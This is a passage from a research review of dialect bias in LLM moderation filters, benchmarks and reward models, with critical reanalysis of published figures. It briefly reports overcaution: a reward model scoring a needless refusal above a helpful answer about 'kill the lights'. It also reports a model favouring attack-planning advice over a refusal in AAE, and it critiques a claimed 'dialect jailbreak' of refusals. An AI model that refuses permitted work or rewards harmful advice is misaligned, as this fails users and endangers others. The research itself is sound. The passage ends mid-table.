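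In principle, these models can use context that a classifier based on words ignores. Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether they do. A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it among themselves to express pride or affection, as many Black Americans do with the n-word. Reclaimed slurs aren't dialect, since gay men and women of any background use them too, but they are one reason a filter might flag harmless AAE.

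Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. They compared the majority labels with those from four moderation systems and four general-purpose models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

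Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, for which almost every system scored below zero and the best scored 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

These scores are bad, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt didn't give the models that information, which can reverse the meaning of a post. Some of the guard models were also built for a different task. WildGuard mainly checks requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to count its "harmful request" as "derogatory".

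A second prompt told the models to assume the author was a group member and defined both kinds of use. It helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence to the policy saying reclaimed language was allowed. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the filter would also catch less abuse.

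Moderation models may have improved somewhat since the older classifiers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a small guard model from 2025, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. It flagged 52% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which is still high but lower than the roughly 60% to 82% flagged by four systems from 2021.

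### Sixty varieties and a misleading measure

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) ran the widest test of LLM judges. They had five models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties from 10 language clusters, including Arabic, Finnish, Bengali and English. They found the models sensitive to dialect, but disagreement with human raters was the more persistent problem.

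An earlier version of the study, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), gives detailed scores for three fairly small models: Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a version of Mistral NeMo. The team took English statements that people had rated from 1 to 5 for toxicity and converted them into ten English dialects with Multi-VALUE, and into most of the other varieties with machine translation and other tools. The models averaged 96.2% for consistency across dialects but only 49.2% for agreement with humans.

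It would be natural to conclude that dialect hardly matters. The formula doesn't support that:

dialectal consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in the dialect|

Accuracy here means agreement with the human ratings, after grouping them into a few levels. The formula compares two overall accuracies, not two verdicts on the same statement. Suppose a judge rates 100 statements. In SAE it gets the first 50 right and the rest wrong, and in a dialect it gets the first 50 wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so

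dialectal consistency = 1 − |0.50 − 0.50| = 1

The judge scores 100% for consistency even though its rating of every statement changed, because the changes cancel out. The same cancellation can make a mean gap useless, and it is a serious risk when accuracy is only about 49%.

The English results rule out a big drop in overall accuracy. All three models did best on standard English, and their accuracy in dialect was 2.2 to 3.9 points lower on average, depending on the model. But the scores can't show how many individual verdicts changed or whether the models rated dialect as more toxic or less toxic than standard English.

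The low agreement with humans is also hard to interpret. Humans rated the English originals, while the models rated machine-made versions in, for example, a Finnish dialect. If the conversion softened an insult, a model that rated the softer version accurately would agree less with the human rating. The 49% agreement therefore reflects conversion errors as well as the models' mistakes.

*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tests how often four models change their hate-speech verdicts when a text signals one of five linguistic identities. Adding dialect features to the text changed the verdict more often than stating the speaker's identity did, and larger models changed their verdicts less. However, adding dialect altered the text much more than stating the identity did. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the identity was stated in a short phrase before the text ("The [ethnicity] person said"),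 whereas a small Llama model rewrote the whole text in dialect. A full rewrite would probably change more verdicts than a short phrase would, even if it stayed in Standard American English.

### Three filters, three patterns

The clearest evidence that filters differ comes from the image-prompt audit by Kim and colleagues. The 23,080 prompts that GPT-5.4 had put into dialect went through three text filters:

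- NSFW-T is an open classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe.
- LatentGuard turns a prompt into a vector and flags it if it is close enough to the vectors for a list of harmful concepts.
- The third is OpenAI's moderation service.

The table shows the change from SAE in percentage points, with the typo-controlled bias gap in brackets. The NSFW-T figures are for harmless prompts, so a positive number means more false flags. The figures for the other two filters are for harmful prompts, so a positive number means the filter caught more of them.

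| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless prompts | LatentGuard, harmful prompts | OpenAI, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | +16.8 (+16.8) | +15.1 (+18.8) | −3.1 (−2.0) |
| Chicano English | +28.2 (+28.3) | +7.9 (+10.5) | −1.9 (−1.5) |
| Singapore English | +5.7 (+5.3) | +4.7 (+7.2) | −1.5 (−1.1) |
| Indian English | +0.1 (0.0) | −2.7 (−0.9) | −0.2 (+0.1) |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 (−7.4) | +4.4 (+5.9) | −4.6 (−1.8) |

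NSFW-T flagged 32.4% of the harmless prompts in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, compared with 15.6% in SAE. An AAE description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.69 for toxicity, while the SAE version scored 0.07. But the filter flagged only 8.0% of the harmless prompts in Jamaican English, so it didn't over-flag every dialect.

LatentGuard flagged 37.3% of the harmful prompts in SAE and 52.4% in AAE, so it worked better in AAE on this measure. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, which seems wrong because a safety filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. LatentGuard also flagged more harmless prompts in AAE (8.1%) than in SAE (3.8%), but typos caused all but 1.2 points of that increase.

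By contrast, OpenAI's service caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect, with 30.0% in SAE, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Typos explain more than half of the Jamaican drop. The rest is small compared with the 70% of harmful prompts the service missed in SAE, though the benchmark's categories of harm may not match OpenAI's. In a smaller test outside English, the service's detection rate fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, a bigger drop than for any of the English dialects.

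There are two reasons to be cautious about the table's apparently good results for Indian English. The first is that GPT-5.4 may not have changed the harmful prompts much, which would leave little dialect for a filter to react to. The Indian English versions had a CLIP similarity of 0.97 to the originals, compared with 0.70 for the Jamaican versions.

The other is PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a learned safety instruction to every prompt before the image generator runs. With harmless SAE prompts, it pulled the image noticeably away from the request 20.2% of the time. The figure was 39.7% for Indian English and between 42% and 50% for the other four varieties. The measure is crude, because it counts any large drop in similarity between image and request, including drops caused by blurring or a changed layout. Still, the increase is large and appears in all five varieties. Another safeguard,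 which steers the image during generation, showed no such increase.

All of these numbers depend on machine-made dialect that no native speaker checked, and the biggest one comes from the harmless Chicano English prompts, whose conversions were the least faithful. The audit is good evidence that the three filters respond differently to the same rewritten prompts. It is weaker evidence about how often a real Chicano English speaker would run into NSFW-T's mistakes. (The team also retrained a filter to reduce the gap, which is a separate question.)

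### Does dialect get past a model's refusals?

Chatbots can act as their own safety filter by refusing to answer. Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect cuts these refusals to almost nothing, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak."

The study gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some conditions, a short bio described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who was a sales executive. In others, there was no bio, and the instruction was in AAE, Singapore English or plain SAE. Only the instruction, not the Wikipedia text, was ever in dialect. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results are all from Gemma.

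Nearly all of the refusals were what the paper calls soft ones, where the model asked for the full prompt or otherwise failed to complete the sentence:

| Condition | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Bio says the user is Black | 28.6% |
| Bio says the user is white | 20.0% |
| Bio says the user is Singaporean | 18.5% |
| No bio, instruction in AAE | 5.3% |
| No bio, instruction in SAE | 4.3% |
| No bio, instruction in Singapore English | 0.7% |

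The headline figure, a 23.3-point fall in soft refusals, is the difference between the first row and the fourth. But the AAE prompt in the fourth row both adds dialect and drops the bio. In the fifth row, which drops the bio but stays in SAE, soft refusals fall by 24.3 points, so AAE explains none of the fall. Gemma refused slightly more often with AAE than with plain SAE (116 times against 95), a difference small enough to be chance.

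The paper's statistical analysis makes this easy to miss because it puts the plain SAE prompt in the same "implicit" category as the two dialects. Its main estimate for that category compares the white user's bio with the plain prompt, and neither contains dialect.

The rate for Singapore English, however, really was lower than the plain prompt's, by 3.6 points. With just one instruction per variety, this difference could equally be due to dialect or wording. For example, the Singapore English instruction asked the model to write an "answer", while the SAE one asked for a "response". Testing several differently worded instructions in each variety would help to separate the two effects.

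"Jailbreak" is also the wrong word for what happened. The sentence openings were harmless, so the experiment can't show whether dialect helps anyone get a harmful request past Gemma. A request for the rest of an unfinished sentence isn't obviously the result of a safety rule, and only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The white user's bio produced the most outright refusals (15, against 7 for the Black user's).

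The claim that dialect users get less "sanitized" answers rests on very small differences. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to present its subject negatively. The score was 0.006 higher with AAE than with plain SAE, and 0.016 higher with Singapore English. Their claim that dialect also brought the answers closer to the original Wikipedia text than SAE did is true of Singapore English, but the answers to AAE instructions were slightly further away.

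The bios provide more convincing evidence. Gemma failed to complete the sentence for 8.6% more of the prompts when the user was Black than when the user was white, although only one word of the prompt had changed. Models tend to describe Black people in flattering terms when a prompt names them, yet this model was less helpful when the prompt identified the user as Black. But this is an effect of stated identity, not of dialect.

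### Is "over-flagging" the right description?

The claim that filters over-flag dialect is right for AAE in the 2019 classifiers and in NSFW-T, though unmatched tweets and added slang make the size of the effect uncertain. It is wrong as a general description, because the direction of the error depends on both the filter and the variety. NSFW-T flagged less harmless text in Jamaican English than in SAE, OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful text in most of the dialects, and Gemma treated AAE instructions much like plain ones.

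Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters both over-flag and miss harm because they judge a text by its words and surface form instead of by what it does. That could explain the mixed results. A dialect version might add a word that a filter associates with abuse, or respell one that the filter needs to recognize a threat. The argument is plausible but mostly untested for dialects of English. Their experiment covered 11 languages, and two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.

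Their results show why it is risky to measure only over-flagging. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a larger guard model, flagged 19.9% of the harmless test sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest rate of any language. But it also missed 77.1% of the Hindi sentences that expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, compared with 8.6% in English. Judged only on over-flagging, OpenAI's service would also appear fair to speakers of English dialects, because it flagged almost no harmless prompts in any of them.

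## How well do models read Indian, Nigerian and other regional Englishes?

A grader or filter can't score a text fairly if its model misreads the text. Misreading is easier to test than prejudice because some tasks have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the writer. For example, an exam question has a right answer, and most restaurant reviews are clearly positive or negative. Researchers have run tests like these mainly on AAE and Indian English, and hardly at all on Nigerian English.

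### Reviews and Reddit comments

The best human-written test of Indian English is *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Google reviews of places in Australian, British and Indian cities and comments from Reddit forums about the three countries. It leaves out reviews of tourist attractions, which visitors might have written, and includes only reviews with two or four stars, because a model could classify one-star and five-star reviews too easily. One native speaker of each variety labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not.

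The team trained nine models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The scores are macro-averaged F-scores, which give the two labels equal weight however common each one is. A perfect model scores 1. About three-quarters of the reviews are positive, so a model that called every review positive would be right 75% of the time but would score only 0.43. These are the averages when the models trained and tested on the same variety:

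| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Models do worst on Indian English every time, and the gap is very large for reviews. It is hard to know how much of the gap is due to dialect, though, because the texts aren't matched pairs. The Indian reviews are shorter (44 words on average, against 64 for Australian and 72 for British ones), which gives a model less information. Many of the texts may also contain few dialect markers. An Indian and a British annotator each guessed the origin of 300 texts, and their agreement with the true origin was only fair to moderate (kappa 0.41 and 0.34).

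Some Indian Reddit users mix Hindi or another language into their English, which probably lowers the Reddit scores. Language mixing can't explain the gap in reviews, because a language detector was 99% confident on average that the Indian reviews were in English. A failed training run doesn't explain the gap either. The model Qwen2.5 averaged 0.45 on reviews across the three varieties, about what it would have scored by always answering "positive", but leaving it out would raise the Indian average to 0.72 at most.

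The labels might explain more of the gap. In a pilot, the team trained a small model to predict whether a review had two stars or four. It scored 0.79 for Australian reviews, 0.81 for British ones and 0.76 for Indian ones, so the Indian gap was small when the labels came from the reviewers' own ratings. The pilot used a different model, so the comparison is rough. The Indian annotator's labels don't look careless, though. Agreement with a second annotator was slightly higher for the Indian labels than for the Australian ones (kappa 0.65 against 0.61, on 50 texts each). I would still want several people to relabel the Indian reviews before blaming the whole gap on the language.

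Srirag and colleagues also tested their best model, Mistral, on varieties it hadn't been trained on. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, but training it on one variety raised its sarcasm score for that variety and noticeably lowered it for the others. This is plausible because sarcasm often depends on local knowledge. It can also depend on the conversation, as in one comment that Mistral got wrong: "Atleast Spiderman covered his face before answering." A speaker of any variety would need to read the thread to be sure that comment was sarcastic.

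### Newer models on the same texts

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag et al., 2026) tested three newer but fairly small models on the BESSTIE tasks. Before any dialect training, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B scored 85 to 87 out of 100 for sentiment and 34 to 38 for sarcasm. These scores pool the three varieties, so they can't show whether the models still do worse on Indian English than on the other two.

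The paper doesn't name its metric, but the sarcasm scores are poor by any of the usual ones. About a quarter of the Reddit test comments are sarcastic. If the team used the same comments, a program that gave every comment the same answer could score above 40 on accuracy, macro-averaged F-score or F-score for sarcastic comments alone.

Further training on regional English had mixed effects. The team trained each model on about 20 million more tokens (words or pieces of words) from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, including Indian and Nigerian English. Qwen's sarcasm score rose from 37.5 to 42.8, but Llama's fell from 38.3 to 34.9 and Gemma's fell from 34.4 to 12.5. The team also published scores for models it had adapted to one variety each. Those scores come from different models, so they don't show how well a single model reads all three varieties.

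A separate experiment tested whether an LLM judge can recognize a variety at all. Painter and colleagues trained versions of Llama to write in each of the three varieties. Two people per variety, and Microsoft's Phi-4 model, then compared their replies with those of an ordinary version and chose the more dialectal one. These are the shares of choices, leaving out ties, that went to the dialect-trained version:

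| Variety | People | Phi-4 | Phi-4 with a list of the variety's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern British | 87% | 32% | 60% |
| Indian | 84% | 71% | 96% |
| Australian | 48% | 43% | 81% |

Phi-4 mostly failed to recognize Northern British English until the prompt described it. That could matter for a model judge told to ignore dialect, since it may have to recognize the dialect first. The human choices are not a very reliable standard, though, because the two Indian raters agreed in only 28% of their comparisons and the two Australian raters in 32%.

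### Exam questions with converted grammar

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of unreliable labels. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of such questions. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. The researchers used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based converter, to put the questions, but not the answers, into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singapore and Southern US English.

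Indian English lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. In the ninth, Gemma on MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The losses for Singapore English were mostly slightly larger, up to 5.6 points.

On the full set of MMLU questions, including those the program left unchanged, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.7 points lower in Chicano English than in SAE. That is a loss of about 1.2 points on the questions that changed. The published loss of 6.1 points is larger because it compares the score on the 6,772 changed questions with the score on all 11,672 SAE questions. The Indian English figures don't have this problem, because the program changed nearly every question.

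### Why the biggest losses are inflated

Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second analysis, which includes only the questions a model had answered correctly in SAE. The losses are much bigger in this analysis. On MMLU in Indian English, Gemma's accuracy fell by 18.7 points, even though it had risen on the full set of converted questions.

Both figures are correct. The second analysis includes only the questions the model answered correctly in SAE, so accuracy starts at 100% and any change in an answer can only lower it. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options would get 25% of the SAE questions right. If it guessed again on dialect versions of the questions it got right, it would get 25% of them right, and its accuracy would appear to fall by 75 points even though dialect had no effect. It would also get 25% right among the questions it first got wrong, and if these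 were included, the gains would exactly cancel the losses.

The change in overall accuracy counts both:

change in accuracy = share of answers that became right − share of answers that became wrong

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct roughly how many answers changed in each direction for the 11,554 MMLU questions in Indian English:

| Model | Became wrong | Became right | Published change in accuracy | Published change, SAE-correct questions only |
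|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 735 | 810 | +0.6 | −18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 620 | 410 | −1.9 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 760 | 450 | −2.7 | −9.2 |

Gemma got 34% of the SAE questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. GPT-4o-mini's loss is real (McNemar's test gives a χ² of about 79), but it is 2.7 points, not 9.2.

The team ran the second analysis to show where a model can answer a question in SAE but not in dialect. This works if a correct SAE answer means the model knew the answer. Scores on reworded SAE questions would show how often that is true, but neither this study nor the VALUE tests of single features included them.

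### Do three grammar rules explain most of the loss?

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time and found three that each greatly reduced performance. One replaces "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". Another drops "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and the third turns "you" into "y'all". Each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from full conversion, and for 64% to 85% of it in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English.

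These percentages cover only questions to which the rule applies. The "it" rule applies to about 1,600 of the roughly 33,000 questions, so it can't explain most of the loss across the whole test. The percentages also come only from questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. If the model was unsure of an answer, almost any edit might change it, and the team would attribute the change to whichever rule it applied first.

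The losses were 3.1 points for "it", 1.3 for "y'all" and 1.0 for the missing verb, averaged over the questions to which each rule applies. None of the three is on the paper's list of rules that cause losses for Indian English. The largest losses on that list came from all-purpose question tags such as "isn't it" (2.3 points) and moving a phrase to the front of the sentence (1.8 points).

*Trans-EnV* reports a much larger figure, with accuracy falling by up to 46.3%. It used language models guided by linguists' descriptions to convert six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English. With seven models, there were potentially about 1,600 combinations of model, benchmark and variety, so we can infer very little about a typical result from the worst one.

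### Reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote

The best evidence on human-written dialect and reasoning comes from ReDial, a benchmark for which Lin, Mao and colleagues had speakers of African American English rewrite problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The models they tested included GPT-4o, and almost all did significantly worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

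Yang repeated the test with newer models on a modified version of about 1,200 problems. When the models reasoned step by step, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | SAE | AAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3, larger version | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
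| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |

All eight models also did worse in AAE when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, which is about a third more errors. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and the gap may have changed. In a few cases, a model did better in AAE on an individual task. For instance, Qwen 3 8B solved 74.7% of the planning problems in AAE and 68.9% in SAE.

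Unfamiliar text doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. In a group of smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 1.2 points at most. Models could predict AAE more easily than SAE text with 15% of its characters missing, but they made more mistakes on the AAE.

The result assumes that the rewriters kept every detail of the problems. GPT-5.5's gap is about 37 problems out of 1,200, so much of it could come from a few dozen logic puzzles or word problems in which the rewriting made a condition less clear. Yang also corrected grammar mistakes in some of the SAE originals, which may have made them slightly easier. Even so, every model did worse on the AAE versions, which is fairly convincing evidence that AAE makes these problems harder for them.

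ReDial and the converted exam questions both suggest that most models do worse on dialect, usually by a few points. A grader that misread a few extra answers in every hundred would put the students who wrote them at a disadvantage, and the problem would be hard to catch by looking at individual scores.

### Nigerian English or Nigerian Pidgin?

Models asked for Nigerian English tend to write Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. The linguist Maria Kuteeva describes an example in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a discussion by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026). She asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite the abstract of an academic article in Nigerian English, and the output included "Dem still dey follow the same old pattern". A Nigerian academic writing formal English might use "discussed about", but wouldn't put "dem" and "dey" in an abstract.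 Christian Mair, another linguist in the discussion, reports the same result from his own prompts, and found that requests for Jamaican English produced a lot of Jamaican Creole.

Kuteeva's example is one response to one prompt, and Mair gives no counts. The pattern suggests that these models don't separate Nigerian English from Pidgin when they use the label "Nigerian English". It is weaker evidence about how well they read, because a model might have learned to connect the label with Pidgin and still understand a Nigerian newspaper.

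People also blur the line between Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Akinsande (2020), in *Semantic Enrichment of Nigerian Pidgin English for Contextual Sentiment Classification*, calls Pidgin a "Nigerian English adaptation", although his main point is that the two need different tools. Many Pidgin words look like English words but mean different things, so a program built for English can misjudge whether a tweet is positive.

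Confusing Nigerian English with Pidgin would matter most in two situations. A researcher who used a model to write Nigerian English test texts could end up testing Pidgin. And an LLM judge told to accept Nigerian English might accept Pidgin but still mark down formal Nigerian English. Nobody seems to have tested the second possibility.

The Pidgin that generative AI has learned may not be the kind that most Nigerians speak. In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani and Shode (2024) distinguish Naija, which has about 120 million speakers, from the West African Pidgin that the BBC uses for news across several countries. The two differ in vocabulary and word order, and the paper concludes that generative AI is based only on the BBC's kind.

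### What researchers have tested

Tests of Nigerian text mostly leave out Nigerian English. *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment, covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin. *Wazobia Eval* (2026) tests emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning, but only in Pidgin. Hate speech datasets are a partial exception. According to *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), the few earlier datasets for Nigeria were either entirely in English or contained less than 8% Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Researchers could use the English posts to study how filters handle Nigerian English, but they would have to identify posts with its features and compare the results with those for SAE versions.

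Fleisig and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on comprehension. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including Nigerian, Kenyan, Indian, Jamaican and Singapore English. According to Ugwuanyi's summary, replies to the nonstandard varieties showed 9% more comprehension failures and 25% more demeaning content than replies to Standard American English. Both models are obsolete, and an average across varieties can hide a large problem with one variety.

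The table below shows what kind of dialect text the available tests use. "Human" means people wrote it, and "converted" means it was produced only by a program or a language model. "None known" means no direct test has turned up, and "unclear" means one may or may not exist. The TOEFL essays by Hindi and Telugu speakers don't count here as a grading test of Indian English.

| Variety | Sentiment or sarcasm | Questions with known answers | Replies to messages | Moderation | Grading |
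|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Indian | Human | Converted | Human | Converted | None known |
| British | Human | Unclear | Human | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australian | Human | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore | Unclear | Converted | Human | Converted | Unclear |
| Jamaican | Unclear | Unclear | Human | Converted | Unclear |
| Chicano | Unclear | Converted | Unclear | Converted | Unclear |
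| Appalachian and Southern US | Unclear | Converted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nigerian | None known | Unclear | Human | Unclear | None known |
| Kenyan | Unclear | Unclear | Human | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ghanaian and Philippine | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

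## What do reward models do with dialect?

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model, so a gap in scores between dialects can change how that second model writes. A gap doesn't always have this effect, because training ignores some differences between scores.

### From preferences to scores

Developers usually turn annotators' choices between two replies into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

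P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with the same score each win half the time. A lead of 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 points wins 88%. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

−log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply)

The formula can also be used to calculate a score difference from a preference rate. Suppose annotators compare replies that differ only in dialect and pick the Standard American English (SAE) one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score SAE higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, whether or not the annotators had a good reason for their preference.

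Recruiting some AAE speakers wouldn't necessarily remove the gap. Say 20 of 100 annotators speak AAE and pick the AAE reply 80% of the time, while the other 80 pick it 20% of the time. The AAE reply then wins 32% of all comparisons, which gives SAE a lead of about 0.75 points, and the model applies that lead to every user, including the AAE speakers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that diverse annotators can still produce a reward model with one dominant set of preferences if developers collapse the annotators' disagreements into a single number.

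Annotators probably see very few pairs like these. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over the public preference data behind 13 reward models, and the average probability of AAE was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAE written by people. So most of any dialect gap must come from how the model extrapolates from SAE, and reward models can extrapolate badly from surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favored jargon and vague statements more than people did.

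Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model itself on the comparisons. It can still act as a judge, because the training raises the probability of good replies and lowers that of bad ones:

score(reply) = log [P(reply) after DPO / P(reply) before DPO]

### Picking the better reply in AAE

Mire and colleagues tested 17 models, five of which were DPO models. They started with 2,985 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. They used GPT-4o to find the items that contained code and dropped them, since rewriting a program's keywords would break it. This left 1,843 items. They then translated the prompts and both replies into AAE using ten of VALUE's grammar rules and PhonATe's respellings.

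In SAE, the models picked the better reply 70% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average). The drop was significant for 12. The most accurate model, internlm2-20b-reward, fell from 89% to 85%, so it made about a third more mistakes.

The models sometimes favored harmful advice and sometimes favored needless refusals. When a prompt asked how to kill a disliked person, one model scored a refusal higher in SAE but scored advice on planning the attack higher in AAE. Another model scored a refusal above a helpful answer when the user only wanted to "kill the lights" in a room.

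The conversion also garbled some replies. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct reply became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" because the rules removed the "is" between the last two numbers. The wrong reply, "22.5", contained nothing to convert, and the model scored it higher. The bad reply in the iPhone PIN example, "1234", was also left unchanged. Other replies contained text that no AAE speaker writes, such as "divusity" for "diversity" and "wase to manned" for "ways to manage".

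A longer reply gives the program more chances to do this damage. In the published examples, the better reply is often much longer than the worse one, so conversion hurts it more. If the whole benchmark has that imbalance, some of the 4-point drop comes from garbled text rather than dialect. The team picked these examples because the models got them wrong, so the examples may be worse than average. The experiment had no control with equally misspelled SAE replies, which would have shown how much of the drop was noise.

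RewardBench's labels mark which reply was better in SAE, and Mire and colleagues also assume that the same reply is still better after conversion. That seems fair for most items, but not for one where "9 is 5" has become "9 5".

### Do AAE replies get lower scores?

Accuracy can't show whether a model scores everything in AAE lower, so the team also compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions of the same text. For the converted replies, all 17 models scored the SAE versions higher on average, with medium to large effects (Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03).

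The results were very different for the 2,365 human-written pairs, which came from the collections by Groenwold and Deas. Nine models scored AAE significantly higher, six scored SAE significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. The effects ranged from 0.65 in favor of AAE to 0.34 in favor of SAE.

The type of model seems to matter. The three largest effects in favor of AAE all came from DPO models. The published effects average 0.28 in favor of AAE for the five DPO models and close to zero (0.02 in favor of SAE) for the other 12. Length may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. A DPO score adds up a term for every token in the text, and Groenwold's rewriters had to expand acronyms, which would lengthen the SAE versions. If the terms for tweets tend to be negative, longer texts would score lower for reasons unrelated to dialect.

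Mire and colleagues also used the classifier to estimate how strongly each text resembled AAE, then correlated that estimate with the text's score. On the human-written texts, the correlation was negative for nine models and positive for eight. A negative correlation means that texts more like AAE tended to get lower scores, though the paper's main text says the opposite in one place. This analysis compares different tweets, so topic and swearing could affect the correlation as much as grammar does.

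Neither set of texts can settle whether reward models give lower scores to AAE, because the converted replies contain spellings nobody uses and the tweets aren't replies to anything. There is strong evidence that the models give lower scores to the converter's output, but only weak evidence that they do the same to AAE as people write it.

### Replying to someone who writes in AAE

A reward model might score SAE replies higher only because the prompts are in SAE and a matching reply is more natural. If so, an AAE prompt should reverse the preference, or at least shrink it a lot. Mire and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the dialect of the reply.

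The prompt's dialect made very little difference. SAE replies scored higher in all 17 models, whether the prompt was in SAE (average d of 0.62) or AAE (0.57). For tulu-2-dpo-7b, the gap was slightly larger with the AAE prompt (0.45 against 0.40).

The replies came from the same converter, though, and a reply with "information" should score higher than one with "infermation" whatever the user's dialect. The experiment rules out the idea that these models simply reward replies that match the user's dialect, but it can't show that they would score a well-written AAE reply lower.

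*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a related test with real AAE. The test split tweets in two and measured the probability that six open chat models assigned to an SAE ending and an AAE ending. All six gave the SAE ending a higher probability even after an AAE beginning, and the preference was strongest for tweets with features such as negative concord ("ain't nobody").

Asking the models directly which ending was better gave less consistent results. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose SAE about 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time. But in a separate sample of 2,000 pairs from the same collection, Gemma-3 chose AAE only 43% of the time, so Gemma-3 may not be a real exception.

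These are chat models, not reward models. Gemini also generated all the SAE endings, and text from one language model tends to be easy for another to predict, which would favor SAE here. A fairer test would use SAE endings written by people.

### The same answer to a question in AAE

Yang reversed the experiment, changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. The questions were the ReDial problems that AAE speakers had rewritten, so these results don't depend on a converter. Ten reward models scored the correct answer after each version of the problem.

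A positive gap in the table means the answer scored higher after the SAE problem. The d values are the published t statistics divided by the square root of 1,200, the number of problems.

| Reward model | Average gap, in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | +0.32 | +0.22 |
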